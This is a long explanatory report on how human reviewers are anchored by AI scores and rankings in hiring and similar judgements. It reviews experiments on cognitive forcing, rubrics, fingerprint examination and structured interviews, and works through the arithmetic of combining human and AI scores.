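The AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues outperformed most of the doctors. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) used a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Their 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. When the AI was wrong, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different one.

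Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some of them also saw how confident the AI was. The rest used one of three designs meant to make people think before accepting a suggestion, which Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing: the score-first order, a 30-second delay, or a button that revealed the suggestion. Each participant tried two designs.

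| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Buçinca and colleagues published these figures only for the three categories, not separately for the score-first order. They found no significant differences among the three forcing designs. The experiment therefore supports making people think before they accept the AI's suggestion, but it gives no reason to prefer a recorded first answer to a delay or a button.

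When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of people who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. Overall accuracy rose by only one point, so people must have lost accuracy when the AI was right. If a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, a rough calculation from the table puts accuracy when the AI was right at about 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately and about 67% for people with a forcing design. The 19-point gain applied to a quarter of the meals and the 5-point loss to three quarters, so they nearly cancelled out.

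Even with cognitive forcing, wrong AI suggestions made people much less accurate. 27% found the right ingredient, compared with 49% of people who judged the same meals without AI. If the score-first participants were typical of the forcing group, nearly half of those who were right at first switched to a wrong answer. The veterinary radiologists behaved very differently, but they were specialists doing familiar work. People who aren't sure which ingredient contains the most carbohydrate have more reason to accept a suggestion, as a new recruiter might when judging candidates for an unfamiliar job.

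Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by their need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They concluded that cognitive forcing mostly helped people who scored high on it. When the AI was wrong, the rate of getting both choices right rose from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers, and only the high scorers' improvement was significant. But both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. The evidence that high scorers benefited more is therefore weaker than the conclusion suggests.

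Participants rated the forcing designs somewhat more complex (2.95 out of 5) than the designs that showed the AI's suggestion immediately (2.64). Average trust and willingness to use the system were also slightly lower, but not significantly. Among people who enjoyed effortful thinking, both fell significantly, with trust dropping from 3.89 to 3.56. If an employer asks recruiters which workflow they prefer, some of the people the forcing designs help most may therefore complain about them.

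### Predicting risk

The remaining direct comparisons of the two orders come from predictions about defendants and borrowers. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, used real cases with known outcomes, so the right answers did not depend on expert opinion. In one experiment, 1,156 people estimated the risk that a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date. In the other, 732 estimated the risk that a borrower would default on a loan. The participants were not judges or loan officers. Each made 40 predictions, in steps of 10 percentage points.

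Green and Chen scored each prediction with the formula

score = 1 − (predicted risk − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If someone predicts a 30% risk and the borrower repays the loan, the score is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. If the borrower defaults, it is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Someone who answers 50% every time always scores 0.75.

| | Defendants | Borrowers |
| --- | --- | --- |
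| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Algorithm's prediction shown from the start | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Score first, before seeing the algorithm's prediction | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Score first, final prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The score-first order produced the best human predictions in both experiments, ahead of versions in which Green and Chen added an explanation, gave feedback on outcomes, or filled in the algorithm's prediction as the default answer. Compared with showing people the algorithm's prediction from the start, it raised the average score by 0.008 for defendants and 0.011 for borrowers, differences that were significant but very small. For defendants, scoring first closed about 60% of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm, compared with about 46% when people saw the prediction from the start.

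Most of the improvement over people without an algorithm was already there in participants' first predictions, made before they saw the algorithm's prediction for that case. Green and Chen suggest that seeing its predictions for earlier cases had trained them. Participants may simply have learned that 50% was usually too high, which a few of the algorithm's predictions would have been enough to show. About 32% of the defendants had broken the terms of their release, and predicting 30% for every defendant would have scored 0.781, almost the same as the final score-first average.

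The algorithm's influence on these first predictions was useful because the algorithm was well calibrated. Recruiters could adopt an AI's mistakes in the same way, such as marking down career breaks. Even if an employer reveals the AI's scores in batches, recruiters can apply what they learned from one batch to the next.

Scoring first did not make people better judges of the algorithm. Each participant saw a different sample of cases, so the algorithm was more accurate for some people than for others. In both experiments, score-first participants tended to rate it as more accurate when it had performed worse on their cases. They also didn't rely on it more for the cases where its predictions were better. Their scores therefore improved for some reason other than an ability to recognise its errors.

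The defendant's race affected how people used the algorithm. When it predicted a higher risk than people would have given on their own, participants who saw its prediction from the start moved about half of the way toward it for Black defendants and only 12% of the way for White defendants. That difference of 38 percentage points fell to 7 when participants made their own prediction first. The two differences are not directly comparable, because Green and Chen measured movement from the participant's own first prediction in the score-first order and from the average prediction of people without an algorithm in the other. But a simpler measure shows the same pattern. Relative to the algorithm's predictions, participants rated Black defendants as riskier than White defendants by 2.3 percentage points when they saw its prediction from the start, and by 0.6 points when they predicted first.

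Not every experiment has found a benefit. Fogliato and colleagues cite 2021 work by Fogliato and two other researchers that used a similar set-up and detected neither anchoring nor a difference in performance between the orders. An improvement as small as the one Green and Chen found would be easy to miss. If the true effect is about that size, an employer could benefit more from modestly improving the AI. Green and Chen calculated that, for people who saw the prediction from the start, an algorithm scoring about 1% higher would have produced the same gain as the score-first order.

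### Fingerprints and sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have a related remedy called sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner first studies only the mark from the crime scene, and records its visible features and whether it is clear enough to compare. The examiner then sees the suspect's print. Details that could suggest an answer, such as a confession or a colleague's conclusion, are shared later or not at all. The examiner can revise the first record, but the original and the reason for the change stay on file.

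The method addresses a problem with unclear evidence. A dark spot in a smudged fingerprint might be the end of a ridge or a speck of dirt. An examiner who has already seen a ridge ending at the same place in the suspect's print is more likely to interpret the spot as a ridge ending too.

In sequential unmasking, an examiner first records only a description of the mark, because deciding whether two prints match requires seeing the suspect's print too. A recruiter working in the score-first order can judge an application without the AI's score, so they record a full judgement first and may be more reluctant than the examiner to change it.

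Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim tested the first step of this process in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*. Fingerprint examiners judged whether marks, shown alone or next to another print, were suitable for comparison. They were more likely to call a mark suitable when a non-matching print was beside it, even if the mark was highly unsuitable. This supports judging the mark alone, but the experiment did not test whether the whole procedure reduces wrong identifications.

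Examiners also work with ranked lists much like those in hiring. A computer searches a database for prints that resemble the mark from the crime scene and lists the candidates, most similar first. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, rearranged such lists in three experiments with 23 qualified examiners. The examiners received the lists as part of their normal work and did not know they were in a study, so the results are more realistic than those of most laboratory experiments. The examiners had to compare the mark with every print on the list.

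In the first experiment, each examiner received 160 marks, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidates. Dror and Wertheim left the matching print out of most lists and put it at or near the top or bottom of the rest. Examiners failed to identify the match 26% of the time when it was first, 28% when it was near the top, 31% when it was near the bottom and 26% when it was last. These differences were not significant. However, examiners spent longer on the match when it was first, and when they made a comparison quickly, they were more likely to miss a match that was lower down. The finding about quick comparisons is weaker evidence, because Dror and Wertheim looked for it only after comparing positions alone had shown no significant difference.

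Examiners made only 49 wrong identifications in 55,200 comparisons, but these clustered in the first two positions. In 37 of these cases, the examiner had marked more than one print on the same list as a match, which was probably a slip with the mouse. The other 12 were also concentrated near the top. The rank may have influenced the examiners, but similarity could also explain the pattern, because the computer puts the most similar prints first and these are easier to confuse. Dror and Wertheim argue that similarity can't be the whole explanation, because some errors occurred on lists that contained the true match further down. Their argument is not conclusive, because the marks were of medium or low quality, and the wrong person's print can resemble a poor mark more closely than the true match does.

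In the second experiment, Dror and Wertheim shuffled the prints on some lists to break the link between rank and similarity. Wrong identifications again clustered near the top, although they did not report wrong identifications separately for the shuffled lists. Examiners also missed more matches on shuffled lists than on lists in their original order. In the third experiment, neither shuffling nor the match's position had a clear effect of its own on misses. Across the three experiments, the evidence that rank affects wrong identifications is more consistent than the evidence that it causes misses.

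The extra misses in the second experiment may have happened because examiners still assumed that the best candidates were at the top. The score-first order also starts with a random list, and a recruiter who doesn't know this could read the first files closely and skim the rest, so the software should tell recruiters that the order is random. It should also give each recruiter a different order. People tend to favour the first option even in a random list, so a shared order would benefit the same applicant every time.

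## What a rubric adds to an independent score

A recruiter who gives an application 60 before seeing the AI's ranking has scored it independently, but the 60 may come from a familiar employer's name or a spelling mistake. Another recruiter may give 60 for different reasons, and the first recruiter may be using different criteria by the ninetieth application. Before anyone opens an application, a rubric sets the criteria, how much each one counts, what each level on each scale means, and what evidence a reviewer needs for a score.

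Most research on rubrics comes from school grading and job interviews that did not involve AI, so it is better evidence about how to get a good first score than about how reviewers react to an AI ranking.

### A worked example

Suppose the recruiter's 200 applicants want a job managing software projects. The employer looks at what people in that job do and chooses four criteria, each with a scale from 1 to 5. One application might score as follows:

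| Criterion | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running projects | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Leading people | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Managing a budget | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Writing clearly | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 3.7 |

The 4 for running projects means little unless the employer has described the levels. The descriptions could be:

- 1: worked on projects but was not responsible for any results
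- 2: ran part of a project under someone else
- 3: ran one whole project
- 4: ran at least two whole projects and gives a result for one of them, such as the delivery date or the cost
- 5: ran several projects, including one as large as those in this job, and gives results for each

The recruiter also copies the line of the CV that supports the score. A colleague who disagrees with the 4 can look at the same line.

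Examples help with rubric levels that are hard to put into words, such as those for clear writing. The essay-scoring instructions in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) describe how a committee selects real student essays at various score points, which raters rely on heavily. An employer could select examples from old applications in the same way.

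An application may also contain no evidence on a criterion. Suppose this applicant's CV doesn't mention leading people. If the recruiter enters a 1, the total falls to 3.1. If the recruiter leaves the criterion out and divides by the remaining weights, the total rises to 4.0. That difference could decide who gets an interview, so the employer needs a rule for missing evidence before scoring starts. For a heavily weighted criterion, the best rule may be to ask the applicant.

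*When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) applies this distinction in an automated system for assessing interview answers. The system recommended rejection only if an answer contained explicit evidence of poor practice on at least one criterion, and recommended the candidate only if there was positive evidence on all three. Otherwise it made no recommendation. In a test on 216 invented answers, the system made a recommendation for 85% of them and disagreed with the reference judgement on 3.8% of those recommendations. A simpler system that averaged scores made recommendations for 71% and disagreed on 2.0% of them. The stricter rules about evidence therefore didn't clearly improve the recommendations. The test also can't show which system was more accurate, because the reference judgements came partly from an AI.

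### Criteria that shift to suit a favourite

Without fixed criteria, a reviewer can choose a candidate first and then decide what the job requires. *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) describes experiments on this. In one, participants assessed a male or female applicant for police chief who was either streetwise or well educated. They gave more importance to whichever qualifications a male applicant had, although they didn't see men and women as having different strengths. When participants committed to their criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

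Weights can shift in the same way. Suppose a second applicant for the project job scores 3, 5, 3 and 3, for a total of 3.6 against the first applicant's 3.7. A recruiter who prefers the second applicant might decide that leading people matters more than running projects and swap the two weights. The second applicant then gets 3.8 and the first 3.6. Either set of weights is defensible, so nobody reading the final scores would notice a problem.

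An AI ranking could also create a favourite. A recruiter who sees that the model ranked someone second might decide that the job needs that person's experience. This is an analogy, since Uhlmann and Cohen's participants saw no ranking. But fixing the criteria and weights beforehand would prevent that kind of shift, whatever its cause.

### One impression across every criterion

A reviewer can let one overall judgement determine the scores on all four criteria. Eckes and Jin (2022) explain in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* that raters prone to the halo effect give similar scores on conceptually distinct criteria. Suppose the recruiter is so impressed by the first applicant's budgeting that they raise every other score by one. The scores become 5, 4, 5 and 3, and the total rises from 3.7 to 4.5.

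Similar scores don't prove that this has happened. Someone who runs projects well may also be good with budgets, which Eckes and Jin call true halo. The difference is hard to detect from the scores alone.

A rubric does not remove the halo effect. Zoanetti and Champion (2016), in *Mitigating the Halo Effect*, describe a project to help assessors of musical performances who already had a rubric with several criteria. An employer could have the recruiter score all the applications on one criterion before starting the next, so that a strong budget section is less fresh in the recruiter's mind when they assess the writing. With 200 applications and four criteria, the recruiter would have to look at a file 800 times. Alternatively, the employer could give each criterion to a different person.

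A high AI score, like the impressive budget section, might raise the recruiter's scores on all four criteria. The employer therefore has another reason to hide the AI score until the recruiter has finished the whole rubric.

### Agreement between reviewers

Kahneman, Sibony and Lovallo report in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* that when organisations test supposedly interchangeable professionals, their evaluations often differ by 50% or more. An applicant's chances then depend on who reviews the application. A rubric should reduce these differences because reviewers no longer have to invent their own criteria and scales.

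The clearest numbers come from AI graders. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had language models mark open-ended exam answers against a rubric. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between the graders explained only 0.2%. Lin then removed parts of the rubric and found that nearly all its benefit came from the official answer. When Lin removed that too, the graders' reliability fell from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

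A job application has no official answer, so a hiring rubric probably improves agreement less than an exam rubric does. Sample applications and a description of each score level are the nearest substitute for one. Reviewers also need practice using them. According to Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, earlier research suggests that rubrics don't make teachers' grading more reliable unless the teachers learn to use them. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), physics instructors calibrated their scoring, then marked every exam answer without discussing it or seeing the AI's scores. Recruiters could start by scoring the same ten old applications and comparing their results.

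### Bias in grading

Quinn (2020), in *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*, tested whether clearer criteria leave less room for bias. In an online experiment, 1,549 American teachers read a short story about a weekend, supposedly by a second-grade boy. The story had two versions, identical except for the name of the boy's brother, Dashawn or Connor, which was meant to suggest that the writer was Black or White.

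The teachers first rated the writing on a seven-point scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", with no description of what those levels meant. They then rated it using a four-point rubric for how well the writer recounted an event.

| | Connor version | Dashawn version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At grade level or above (vague scale) | 35% | 30% |
| Recounts an event with some detail, or better (rubric) | 37% | 37% |

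The gap on the vague scale was 4.7 percentage points before rounding, while ratings on the rubric were essentially the same. Teachers' results on an implicit association test did not predict the size of the gap. Wilson and colleagues found much the same with people screening résumés.

The evidence is less precise than the matching 37% figures suggest. If about half the teachers saw each version, the gap on the vague scale has a standard error of about 2.4 points and is barely statistically significant. The rubric ratings have a similar margin of error, so the study could have missed a gap of 4 points there.

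The two scales also measured different things. A teacher could mark the Dashawn version down for grammar or spelling on the vague scale but not on the rubric, which covered only the account of the event. Bias might therefore have disappeared because the rubric left out the qualities on which teachers were biased, not because it described the levels clearly. Quinn acknowledges that the different numbers of points on the scales could have affected the result. All the teachers used the vague scale first, so practice or a second look at the story might also have contributed.

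The result suggests that, in hiring, an irrelevant cue such as a name affects answers to specific questions less than answers to general ones. But an AI score may be relevant, so a rubric that reduces the influence of a name may not reduce the influence of the score.

### What interview research suggests

Job interviews are useful to study because researchers can compare interview scores with how well people later did the job. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same planned questions and the interviewer scores the answers on set scales. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall impression.

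*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the average correlation with job performance was 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Structured interviews had the highest average correlation of all the selection methods compared. If interview scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two random applicants will do the job better about 64% of the time with structured interviews and about 56% of the time with unstructured ones.

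The results behind these averages vary widely between studies. In a 2023 follow-up, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues put the range for structured interviews at 0.18 to 0.66, leaving out the lowest and highest tenths. The same calculation gives about −0.01 to 0.40 for unstructured interviews, so a poor structured interview can do worse than a good unstructured one. Part of the variation may come from how carefully employers design their interviews.

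Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012) question how large the advantage really is. They cite a 1994 analysis that put the correlations at 0.44 and 0.33, a much smaller gap. With those figures, the bet wins about 65% and 61% of the time.

Much of the disagreement concerns how to account for rejected applicants. Researchers can measure job performance only among people who got the job, and if employers hired only high scorers, those people's scores vary less than the scores of all applicants. This narrower range lowers the correlation between interview scores and job performance and makes the interview look less useful than it was, so researchers often adjust the correlation upward. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier analyses had adjusted too much, because most studies used current employees whom the employer had selected in some other way. They made no adjustment where they lacked a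 sound basis for one.

Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the resulting ranking flawed and misleading. They argue that if researchers adjust the figure for one selection method but not another, some of the difference between the methods may come from the adjustment. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of the objections are unrelated to the principle of conservative estimation. Their 2023 follow-up had revised the estimates for cognitive tests and assessment centres, but structured interviews kept the highest average.

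*Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023) adds that part of the gap reflects what the interviews measure. A structured interview may ask about qualities that matter for the job but never come up in an informal conversation. Standard scoring is also only one part of the structure, and a recruiter reading CVs can't ask every applicant the same questions. The interview results therefore support rubrics for CVs only by analogy, and the benefit is probably smaller. They more strongly support drawing the criteria from the job itself, since the methods near the top of Sackett and colleagues' list, such as work samples and job knowledge tests, are also based on the job.

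### Separate scores first, overall judgement last

Kahneman tried a similar approach in the Israeli Army in 1956. Interviewers had been giving recruits a single overall rating, which predicted their later success poorly. He replaced it with separate scores for six traits, including punctuality, sociability and energy. A simple average of the six predicted performance better than an intuitive rating from an unstructured interview. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

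The mediating assessments protocol applies this idea to business decisions. Lovallo and colleagues give it three parts:

1. The decision-makers choose a handful of important questions in advance.
2. People answer each question from the evidence, without being influenced by one another or by the answers to the other questions.
3. Nobody discusses the overall decision until all the answers are in, unless someone discovers a fact that rules an option out.

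When a company considers buying a competitor, for example, the team writes a chapter on each issue and rates how strongly the evidence in it supports the deal. The board then reviews the chapters one by one, and its members say whether they like the deal only after they have reviewed them all.

The protocol is meant to avoid an overall judgement at the start, but an AI ranking provides one. The recruiter could score the four criteria, give an overall judgement, and only then see the AI's score. No published test appears to show that this order reduces the AI's influence, and evidence for the protocol is limited. Lovallo and colleagues describe a venture capital firm that adopted the protocol's main features and believed it had made several better investments, but they say that measuring the effects will take years. In *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, Kahneman and Sibony present it mainly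 as a way to reduce noise, meaning unwanted variation between judgements, so its purpose is broader than reducing the influence of one early score.

Lovallo and colleagues advise against fixed weights, partly because executives reject them as too mechanical and partly because the criteria may interact. For example, a weighted total may overrate someone who runs large projects but can't lead people. That advice suits a board discussing one acquisition, but fixed weights are more practical for 200 applications, because a recruiter who weighs the criteria afresh each time could weigh them differently for each applicant. The recruiter can still record an overall judgement after the total and explain any difference between the two.

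Some requirements shouldn't go into the total score. If the job requires a licence, high scores on other criteria can't make up for not having one. Lovallo and colleagues recommend checking such requirements first, which also saves the recruiter from scoring applications that can't succeed.

### Rubrics and AI advice together

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to judge with or without a rubric and also varied whether they saw an AI's ranking, but several studies show how people respond to an AI when they already have criteria.

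One experiment took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 non-experts evaluated 48 entries to a health equity competition. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, in which the AI gave recommendations on both objective and subjective criteria. An earlier conference version (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) reports that screeners with AI help were more likely to fail an entry, especially on subjective criteria. The AI's written reasons influenced subjective judgements at every level of expertise.

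The AI evidently influenced screeners even when they used fixed criteria, most strongly where the criteria left the most room for interpretation. This suggests that specific descriptions of each score level could reduce the AI's influence. But the objective and subjective criteria covered different things, so the experiment doesn't show that rewriting a subjective criterion would make screeners rely less on the AI.

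The AI's influence sometimes improved decisions. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises later results from Lane and colleagues, in which people made better decisions with AI recommendations that gave no reasons than they did alone. When the same recommendations came with written reasons, people followed them more often but decided no better than they did alone. An employer that reveals the AI's scores after the recruiter has finished might therefore do better to show the relevant lines of the CV than a persuasive paragraph about them.

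Cecil and colleagues gave participants fixed criteria, and Gaudeul and colleagues had professionals state their own, but the AI's advice still influenced people's choices in both studies.

An earlier score can anchor AI judges too, even when they use a rubric. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave judges a scale from 0 to 5 with six labelled bands. It also showed them an earlier score that was presented as genuine but drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. These earlier scores influenced the judges' own. Because all the judges had the rubric, the study can't show whether it weakened the effect, and language models may not respond to a rubric as people do.

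Research on marking student work mostly compares human and AI grades without showing either grader the other's scores. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025), for example, compares the two on 70 handwritten exams. Such comparisons can help an instructor decide whether to use an AI, but they don't measure anchoring. Innovation Growth Lab's *Zooming in or panning out* describes a pilot that comes closer to doing so, though it has no published results yet. In the pilot, one group of evaluators considers novelty and feasibility together, while another receives AI recommendations on them in stages.

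A direct test would need four groups of recruiters. Half the recruiters would use a rubric and half would give a single overall score. Within each half, the experimenter would randomly assign recruiters to see either a high or a low AI score for the same application. If the anchoring index were 0.30 without the rubric and 0.18 with it, the rubric would have reduced the AI's influence by 40%.

### When the AI fills in the rubric

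An employer may want to save time by having the AI complete the rubric and the recruiter correct it. The recruiter then has an anchor on every criterion. Suppose the recruiter would have given the first applicant 4, 3, 5 and 2, but the AI has already entered 5, 5, 5 and 4. The recruiter's total would have been 3.7, and the AI's is 4.9. If the recruiter moves 40% of the way to the AI's score on each criterion, the recruiter's total becomes 4.18.

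Four anchors don't automatically have more influence than one, since the recruiter would also reach 4.18 by moving 40% of the way from 3.7 to a single AI score of 4.9. The main danger is that a completed form gives the recruiter less reason to open the file, because it looks finished and contains evidence for every score. The coloured bars that Cecil and colleagues tested were much like a pre-filled rubric, and they didn't reliably help students spot incorrect advice.

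The evidence in a pre-filled rubric may also depend on the score. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had a language model review 98 pieces of health research that specialists had already reviewed and scored from 1 to 4. The model wrote some reviews without the human score and others after receiving it. When the human score replaced a different score from the model, the reasons in the review tended to change too. Of the points specialists had raised, the model's reviews covered strengths more reliably than weaknesses. If a hiring model behaves similarly, a recruiter who checks only the lines quoted beside a score of 5 will find support for that score and may miss a two-year employment gap on the next page of the résumé.

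Once the recruiter has locked their own scores, seeing the AI's score for each criterion is more useful than seeing only its total. If the recruiter gave 3 for leading people and the AI gave 5, the recruiter can recheck that part of the CV for a team they overlooked. With only the totals of 3.7 and 4.9, the recruiter would have to reread the whole CV.

Employers may also ask an AI to write the rubric. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) surveyed 13 teachers about AI-written rubrics. More than 60% said they could use the rubrics in class, mostly after minor changes, and none reported making major changes. This may be because the rubrics were good, or because the teachers anchored on them. Employers can guard against anchoring by asking people who know the job to list their criteria before they see the AI's rubric.

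### Merit that the rubric leaves out

If the recruiter and the AI use the same rubric, its gaps affect both scores. Suppose an applicant organised relief convoys as a volunteer after an earthquake, and the rubric counts only paid projects. The recruiter and the AI both give the applicant 1 for running projects. If the applicant would otherwise have had the same scores as the first applicant, the total falls from 3.7 to 2.5. A rule that sends large disagreements to a second reviewer wouldn't help, because the recruiter and the AI agree.

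Agreement on a shared rubric is weak evidence that the scores are right. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found that AI judges of research proposals could come close to people's average scores on each criterion without reliably telling strong proposals from weak ones. This can happen when most proposals get similar scores. If people score nearly every proposal between 3 and 4, a judge that always gives 3.5 will rarely be far off, but its scores won't show which proposals are better.

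Rubric items don't guarantee agreement either. In *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT for feedback and evaluation in experimental physics* (2026), an AI marked 57 laboratory reports against rubric items. Its grades averaged 7.91, compared with 8.63 from the instructors, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.38. An employer can't assume that a recruiter and a model apply an item like "leads people well" in the same way just because both use the same form.

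Describing a level as "ran a whole project" instead of "held the title of project manager" would have helped the volunteer, because it covers the convoys. But no employer can foresee every kind of merit, so the form should also have a space for important evidence that the criteria don't cover. A recruiter who fills in that space could send the application to a second reviewer, whatever its total score.

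This exception can bring back the problem that fixed criteria were meant to solve, since recruiters may find unusual merit mostly in people they already like. Recruiters should therefore write down the evidence for an exception before seeing the AI's ranking, and the employer should periodically check who benefits. If the same kind of exception keeps coming up, the employer can add it to the rubric for the next round so that it applies to every candidate.

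## Combining the human score and the AI score

After the recruiter has locked a rubric score and the software has revealed the AI's score, the employer must use both to make one decision about each application. How much the AI's score adds to the recruiter's depends on how accurate each is and how often both are wrong in the same way.

### What independence is worth

Treat each score as the application's true merit plus an error. Suppose the recruiter and the AI are both right on average, and each has an error variance (average squared error) of 1. If r is the correlation between their errors, the average of the two scores has an error variance of

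(1 + 1 + 2r) / 4 = (1 + r) / 2

Averaging the scores of two equally accurate judges leaves (1 + r)/2 of one judge's error variance, where r is the correlation between their errors. This fraction is 0.5 when the errors are uncorrelated, 0.60 at r = 0.2, and 0.90 at r = 0.8, so a second judge who mostly repeats the first judge's mistakes removes only a tenth of the error variance.

Reviewers who see the AI's score first make errors that are more correlated with the AI's. Suppose a recruiter's own errors and the AI's are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, but the recruiter sees the AI's score and moves halfway to it before recording a score. The errors in the two recorded scores then have a correlation of about 0.71. If the employer averages the two scores, the AI's opinion effectively gets three quarters of the weight, and the error variance is 0.625, compared with 0.5 if the recruiter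 had scored independently.

Scoring first removes only this source of correlation. The recruiter and the AI still assess the same CV, and both may overrate an applicant who describes a modest job impressively. An AI trained on past recruiters' decisions may also reproduce their preferences.

With several reviewers, anchoring wastes more. Take three reviewers and an AI, all with independent errors of variance 1. The average of the four scores has a variance of 0.25. Now suppose each reviewer sees the AI's score first and moves halfway to it. The average of the three reviewers' scores is then half the AI's score plus a sixth of each reviewer's own opinion, and its variance is

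(1/2)² + 3 × (1/6)² = 0.33

The three reviewers would have reached the same 0.33 without the AI. Anchoring also passes half of any AI error into the panel's average, compared with a quarter when four independent scores are averaged. If the AI overrates an applicant by 20 points, the anchored panel's average is 10 points too high instead of 5.

Adding reviewers doesn't remove the effect of anchoring, because every anchored score contains part of the AI's error. Averaging ten independent reviewers' scores with the AI's gives a variance of 0.09, while averaging the scores of ten reviewers who each moved halfway toward the AI's score gives 0.275. Adding more of these anchored reviewers can't bring the variance below 0.25.

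Adding more AIs also helps only up to a point. If one judge's error has a variance of 1, the average of n equally accurate judges has an error variance of r + (1 − r)/n, where r is the correlation between their errors. With r = 0.5, the variance is 0.67 for three judges and 0.60 for five. Tsuchiya and Baba gave some of their participants advice from three or five AIs instead of one. Using three improved accuracy, but using five didn't improve it further. The AIs had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many mistakes. Participants also relied on the AIs too much when all of them agreed.

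### When the AI is the better judge

So far the AI has been only as accurate as a reviewer. The table shows the results of different weights if the recruiter's error variance is 3, the AI's is 1, and their errors are unrelated.

| Weight on the AI's score | Error variance of the result |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

Anchoring can improve accuracy by accident. A recruiter who drifts halfway to this AI's score cuts the variance by two thirds without judging the AI at all, while one who scores first and then gives the AI a weight of 0.3 reduces it less. If three recruiters each drift halfway, their average has a variance of 0.5, the lowest any weighting can achieve. An equal average of four independent scores has a variance of 0.625.

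In the University of Minnesota dissertation *Debias Human Judgment with a Common Decision Bias*, Shu (2018) deliberately tried to produce this benefit. Shu observed that employers resist formulas and that attempts to remove anchoring mostly fail, and so used anchoring to pull people toward a formula's answer.

The final sample was 1,234 people recruited online. Participants saw five personality scores for each of 40 real employees and rated, from 0 to 100, how unlikely the employee was to behave badly at work. Shu had a separate measure of that behavior. Most participants first saw a suggested rating, which weighted the five scores equally, and said whether it was too high, too low or about right. A control group saw no suggestion.

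The suggestions worked as anchors. People who saw a suggestion gave ratings 10 points from it on average, compared with 17 points in the control group, which did not see it. The average correlation between ratings and actual behaviour was 0.41 with the suggestions and 0.38 without them, a statistically significant but small gain.

People who received suggestions gave less weight to conscientiousness, although Shu had told everyone it was the best of the five predictors. The suggestions probably helped because people applied their weights more consistently across employees. Shu told some participants that the suggestions came from an expert and others that they came from a formula, but this didn't change how far people moved toward the suggestions.

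About 64% of the people given suggestions were more accurate than the suggestions themselves. In this group, moving further from the suggestions went with a larger lead over them, and among the rest it went with a larger deficit. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since someone who copies every suggestion is exactly as accurate as the suggestions. When Shu used plain accuracy instead of accuracy relative to the suggestions, both relationships were much weaker (correlations of 0.10 and −0.17).

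The experiment shows that a reasonable anchor can help people who would otherwise be inconsistent. It gives weaker support for showing recruiters the ranking first, because the employer can get the same benefit more reliably with a formula. If an AI is three times as accurate as a recruiter, a formula can give it a weight of 0.75 on every application, while its weight through anchoring depends on the recruiter's mood and workload. Once every recruiter has seen the AI's scores, the employer also has no independent human scores to test the AI against.

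### Formulas against intuition

A recruiter who chooses a final score after looking at both is combining information by intuition. For decades, psychologists have compared this with combining information by formula. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and a formula predicted how well people would do at work or in education. The experts had all the information the formula had, and often more.

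| Outcome | Correlation with formula's prediction | Correlation with experts' prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
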